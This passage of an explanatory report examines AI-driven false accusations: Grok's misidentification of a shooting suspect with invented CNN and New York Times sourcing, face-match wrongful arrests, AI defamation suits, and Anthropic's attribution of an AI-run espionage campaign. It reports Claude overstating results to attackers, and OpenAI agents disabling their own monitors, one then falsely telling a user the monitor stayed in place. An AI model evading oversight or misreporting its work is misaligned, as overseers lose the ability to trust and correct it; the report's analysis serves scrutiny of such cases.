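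This is a sensible division of labour. If a model mislabels one post in a thousand, a reporter loses a few minutes, while a wrong claim about who funds a group could lead to a lawsuit. But the team is describing its own system, and no outsider has published a comparison of Haystack's labels with a human reader's.

### Chatbots and the wrong suspect

On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. Abels, Briceño and Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that officials had not released a suspect's name by late afternoon the next day. Until officials did, the only justified answer to "Who shot Charlie Kirk?" was that they had not named anyone.

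CBS News found ten posts by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, that misidentified the suspect before officials released the real suspect's name. Grok later acknowledged the mistake, but by then the wrong man's name and face were circulating.

One false accusation began when an account posing as a Fox television station in Reno posted the name and photo of a 77-year-old Canadian man who had nothing to do with the shooting, Futurism reported. Users then asked Grok whether the rumour was true, according to a NewsGuard report in the AI Incident Database. Grok described the man as a registered Democrat from Utah and wrongly credited the identification to news organisations such as CNN and the New York Times, according to a wire report in Gulfshore Business.

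People were using Grok as a fact-checker, but it made the rumour look better sourced than it was. A reader who saw the original post and Grok's answer could have counted a local station, CNN and the New York Times as three sources, when there was only one and it was fake. A program that searched the CNN and New York Times websites for the man's name would have caught the invented sourcing in seconds.

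The description "registered Democrat" hinted at a motive, since Kirk was a prominent ally of President Trump. A party registration would not have explained the shooting, even if the description had been true of the gunman. But many readers would take it as an explanation when it appeared next to an accusation of political murder.

Grok also gave inconsistent answers about the real suspect's politics. After a user suggested that the suspect's social media posts showed support for Trump, it described him as a registered Republican who had donated to Trump, according to The Blaze's *AI chatbots share blame for confusion in wake of Charlie Kirk shooting*. About an hour later, it stated that he had no known political affiliation. As in the WITNESS tests of Gemini, the wording of the question seems to have influenced the answer. An investigator can test for this by asking the same question neutrally,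 then with a false suggestion in each direction.

Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, wrongly identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the person of interest, according to a CBS News finding cited by The Blaze. Many genuine articles about the shooting would have named that man because he was part of the story. Qian found that models made the same kind of error with reports on cyberattacks, listing groups that the reports mentioned only as background.

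AI mistakes also produced false evidence that seemed to clear the suspect. PolitiFact found that when X users asked Grok to sharpen the FBI's photos of him, it produced images of a different person and changed the design on his shirt. Other people then compared these images with the suspect's mugshot and argued that the police had the wrong man. An image tool can't recover a face that the camera didn't record, so it fills in plausible detail.

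Grok even got the event itself wrong, describing a genuine video of the shooting as a comic edit and telling users that Kirk was fine. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may handle such questions better. But the first hours after a shooting will always be difficult, because that is when people most want to know who did it, and there is little evidence yet.

### A face match in Jacksonville

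In September 2026 reporters reported that police in Jacksonville, Florida, had arrested an innocent man after a child-sex sting. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, calls him "Nick". He was 38 and had two young children. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter.

The charges against Nick included soliciting a child online. In *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*, Webster-Bass (2026) reports that the lead officer relied on a face match instead of fully investigating the crime, but did not act dishonestly. The match supported at most a weak attribution. But once police accepted it, any evidence of the real suspect's intent became evidence against Nick. An investigator can therefore have excellent evidence of intent and still accuse an innocent person, because the intent belongs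 to someone else.

Two similar cases involve the same sheriff's office. In the first, police in nearby Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man suspected of trying to abduct a child. The sheriff's office ran security footage from a McDonald's through a face-recognition system, which returned Robert Dillon's name and photo. His lawyer points out in WUSF's *AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) that the result was only "a possible match — a lead". Dillon lived and worked about 300 miles away. Police arrested him anyway, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

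The second concerns Jalil Richardson, a father of ten from Charlotte, North Carolina, who told his story in Action News Jax's *Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home, job*. The software had rated him an 85% match for a man selling a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and Lancaster (2026) reported in *Reason* magazine's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* that time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

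An 85% match is easy to misread as an 85% chance that the software has found the right person. It is a measure of how alike two faces look. Suppose, for illustration, that a database holds ten million people and that one innocent person in 100,000 looks similar enough to score 85% or more. A search would then produce about 100 innocent matches. Even if the culprit is also in the database and scores above 85%, each match has only about a 1% chance of being the right person:

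1 ÷ (100 + 1) ≈ 1%

Other evidence has to establish the rest, and in Richardson's case it supported the opposite conclusion. The time cards should have counted for far more than the match.

Police sometimes try to confirm a match by showing a witness a set of photos. In the lawsuit over Dillon's arrest, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the arrest warrant was based on the false match and on a photo line-up tainted by that match. The software picked Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage, and a witness could easily pick him for the same reason, so using the line-up to confirm the match is a subtle form of circular reporting.

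Suppose a witness chooses the culprit's photo 80% of the time. If the police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to appearance and that person is innocent, the witness might pick him from six photos about one time in six. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike, the witness might pick him 60% of the time. Starting from even odds, these are the chances that the suspect is guilty after the witness picks him:

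| How police found the suspect | Strength of the evidence | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| A tip unrelated to appearance | 0.80 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 4.8 | 83% |
| A face search | 0.80 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.3 | 57% |

The witness does the same thing whether or not software has already selected the suspect for resemblance, but the witness's choice adds little if it has. An AI investigator would make the same mistake if it searched for accounts resembling a firm's and then cited the resemblance as confirmation. Confirmation requires a different kind of evidence, such as payment records for the accounts or, in a criminal case, the suspect's whereabouts.

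A judge ordered Nick's case expunged, but a police report that should have been removed was not. AI investigators that search public records could find such a report and repeat the accusation years later, so they need to check how a case ended before they mention an arrest.

### Lawsuits over false accusations

The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026) reviewed several disputes over AI answers that falsely accused someone, as they stood in mid-November 2026. With one further case against Google, the main American lawsuits look like this:

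| Case | The disputed statement | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun rights group | May 2025: OpenAI won |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Starbuck took part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021 | August 2025: settled |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | The state attorney general was suing the company | January 2026: back to state court |
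| Starbuck v. Google | Starbuck had committed sexual assault | July 2026: the judge refused to end the case |
| Keene v. Google | Keene was serving a life sentence for murder | September 2026: part of the case may proceed |

No court in these cases has yet held an AI company liable. The only ruling in the table on whether a company was responsible went in OpenAI's favour. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money while he was a group's finance chief. Walters had never held that job, and the complaint contained no such accusation.

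The Georgia court ruled against Walters because the journalist had not believed the answer and a reasonable reader in the same position would not have taken it as fact. The court also found that Walters had not proved that OpenAI was negligent or that the answer had harmed him. 蕃新聞 found no report of an appeal.

The first two reasons do little to protect the publisher of an AI investigator's report. The journalist in the Walters case had the real complaint and could see that the answer was wrong. Readers of a published investigation usually have only the report, and tend to trust text with citations. A publisher that presents its report as verified also can't easily argue that nobody would believe it. Under English law, a plain statement that a named man embezzled money would be a level 1 accusation.

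Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta and then Google. Meta settled for an undisclosed sum and took him on as an adviser on political bias and false answers. A settlement does not establish who was right, since a company may pay to avoid the cost of a trial. In July 2026 a Delaware judge rejected Google's attempt to end the second case (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The ruling lets the case continue without deciding whether Google is responsible, but a careless summary could easily misreport it as "a judge found that Google defamed Starbuck".

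The case against Google also involves an intent claim. Public figures in the United States generally have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's theory for proving this, which draws on a chatbot's alleged statements about its maker. Those statements would be poor evidence by themselves, because if Google's chatbot can invent a sexual assault, it could also make up a confession by Google. Internal emails or records of earlier complaints would be much better evidence of what the company knew.

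James Keene's defamation suit against Google also centers on what the company knew. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the complaint he filed in October. Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews kept showing false claims about him until at least late September 2026, long after he had told the company they were wrong. Proving this would show that Google had been warned, but not that anyone there wanted to harm him.

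Google's summary cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but the complaint says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. As with Grok's references to CNN and the New York Times, naming a real source made a false accusation more convincing.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, claims that false statements by Google cost it $24.7 million in 2024. A federal court sent the company's lawsuit back to state court because Google missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The federal court did not consider whether Google's AI summary was defamatory.

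In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, complained that ChatGPT had described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal, when he was actually the whistleblower. His name would have appeared in many accounts of the crime, and a system that links names to events without distinguishing who did what could easily confuse the two roles. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI but never did.

### Anthropic's attribution to a Chinese state-sponsored group

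A company that attributes a cyberattack may never have to prove its claim to police or a court. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that attackers had used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations in September 2025 and broken into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002.

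Anthropic was well placed to establish what happened on its own systems, because it could see what the attackers asked Claude to do and how Claude responded. It estimated from the volume and speed of this activity that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Attributing the attack requires other evidence, such as who opened the accounts, how they paid and which servers they used.

The report includes none of this evidence. It calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored without explaining how Anthropic reached either conclusion. It doesn't name any victims or list technical traces, such as server addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own records. Readers can't check the link to China, and they have to rely on Anthropic's account for much of the attack as well.

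In its shorter web summary, Anthropic adds that it made the attribution "with high confidence". Readers can't tell whether that confidence comes from a payment trail, a tip from a government or the choice of targets. The report also does not discuss rival explanations, such as a private contractor breaking into the same organisations to sell what it found, or a criminal group copying a known Chinese group's habits.

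The intent claim has somewhat better support. The attackers had Claude sort stolen data by its value as intelligence, and the targets are plausible for a spy agency. But criminals also sort stolen data before selling it, and they would be interested in the same organisations. The published facts better support the conclusion that someone systematically stole sensitive data than the conclusion that a state was spying.

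The attribution may still be correct. Anthropic may have had strong evidence and good reasons to keep it private, since naming victims could harm them and publishing technical details could help the attackers avoid detection. It also gave information to the authorities and affected organisations. But it could have described its evidence in general terms, for instance by saying whether the link was based on payments, infrastructure or working hours, and why it had ruled out a criminal group. The OPCW did something similar in its Kafr Zeita report, which withheld the unit commander's name but described the physical evidence.

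Claude also overstated its findings during the attack. It told the attackers it had obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic's investigators used Claude "extensively" to analyse the data from the attack, but the report doesn't explain how they checked its work. They had the original logs to compare it with, but that doesn't show how much they checked.

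A day after publishing the summary, Anthropic corrected a mistake about the speed of the attack. It had originally written "thousands of requests per second" and changed this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The first figure was probably hundreds of times too high. Anthropic handled the correction well, adding a dated note to the same page that quoted both versions. But the error affected evidence for an important claim, because speed was one of the company's main reasons for concluding that the AI had worked largely by itself.

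### OpenAI's open question about intent

OpenAI was more cautious in October 2026, when it reported that two of its AI agents had weakened systems meant to detect misbehaviour. One case happened on October 3, and the company discovered the other on October 6. Both agents were doing internal coding jobs. One then falsely told a user that it had left its monitor in place.

The agents' actions left records, so OpenAI could state with some certainty what they did and which models they ran on, but their motive is less certain. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish their tasks.

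OpenAI was also still investigating whether the models have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation ..." the company said, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

This is close to an ideal example of abstention. OpenAI describes the acts without softening them, offers two explanations and does not choose between them. It says it hopes to learn more by building tests of whether models tend to evade monitoring. An accusing version ("the agents tried to escape oversight") and a reassuring one ("the agents were only following instructions") would both have gone beyond the evidence.

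The false denial is the most suspicious detail, but it doesn't prove intent. An agent may make a false statement to hide something, or because it has lost track of what it did and writes what a successful report would normally contain. Records that an agent considered the safeguards are better evidence of what it took into account than of what it intended. As in Knobe's story about the company chairman, an agent could weaken a safeguard as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

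To test whether agents tend to evade monitoring or are simply too persistent, researchers could give them many tasks in a closed test environment where a harmless component gets in the way, and vary whether that component is a safety monitor or an ordinary tool. Agents that are simply too persistent should interfere with both about equally often. If agents interfered with monitors much more often, even when this didn't help with the task, that would suggest a tendency to evade monitoring.

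OpenAI also has an interest in which explanation is accepted, because over-persistence is less alarming to customers and regulators than deliberate evasion. This gives outsiders a reason to ask for the records and repeat the tests, but not to assume that the evasion was deliberate.

### How common such errors are

None of these cases shows how often AI systems accuse the wrong person. Lancaster reports that the ACLU has identified at least 15 people whom police have arrested since 2019 after incorrect face matches. Calculating an error rate would require the total number of arrests that followed a face match. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 5% of 300 but only 0.05% of 30,000. The count is a minimum because it leaves out people who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, couldn't prove where they were, or never learned that software had identified them.

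Official records may not include wrongful arrests based on face matches. Florida prosecutors keep a "Brady List" of officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. The officer who arrested Nick is not on it because the list is generally for dishonesty, not mistakes, so anyone who used it to count these arrests would miss Nick's case.

The system with more public cases can even be the safer one. Suppose one chatbot falsely accuses someone in 0.1% of a million answers about crimes, and another does so in 10% of a thousand answers. The first produces 1,000 false accusations and the second 100. The first would probably face more lawsuits and worse headlines, although each of its answers is a hundred times less likely to accuse an innocent person.

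The public record overrepresents failures in some fields and successes in others. A face search that leads police to the right person rarely makes the news as an AI story, and a chatbot that replies "the police have not named a suspect" gives people no reason to complain. Newsrooms, however, are more likely to write about a system like Haystack when it has worked.

Cases also can't show whether AI made matters worse. A fake television account, not Grok, first accused the Canadian man. To measure AI's contribution, researchers would have to compare similar investigations with and without it.

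Some of the missing figures would be fairly easy to collect. Police could log every face search, including those that led nowhere, and record how each case ended. BBC Eye could have people label a random sample of posts without seeing Haystack's answers. Researchers could ask chatbots the same neutral question, "Who did it?", every hour after a sample of major crimes and save every answer. The sample should include crimes that police never solve, because a chatbot that always waits for an official name would do well on those, while one that repeats the leading rumour would be wrong every time.
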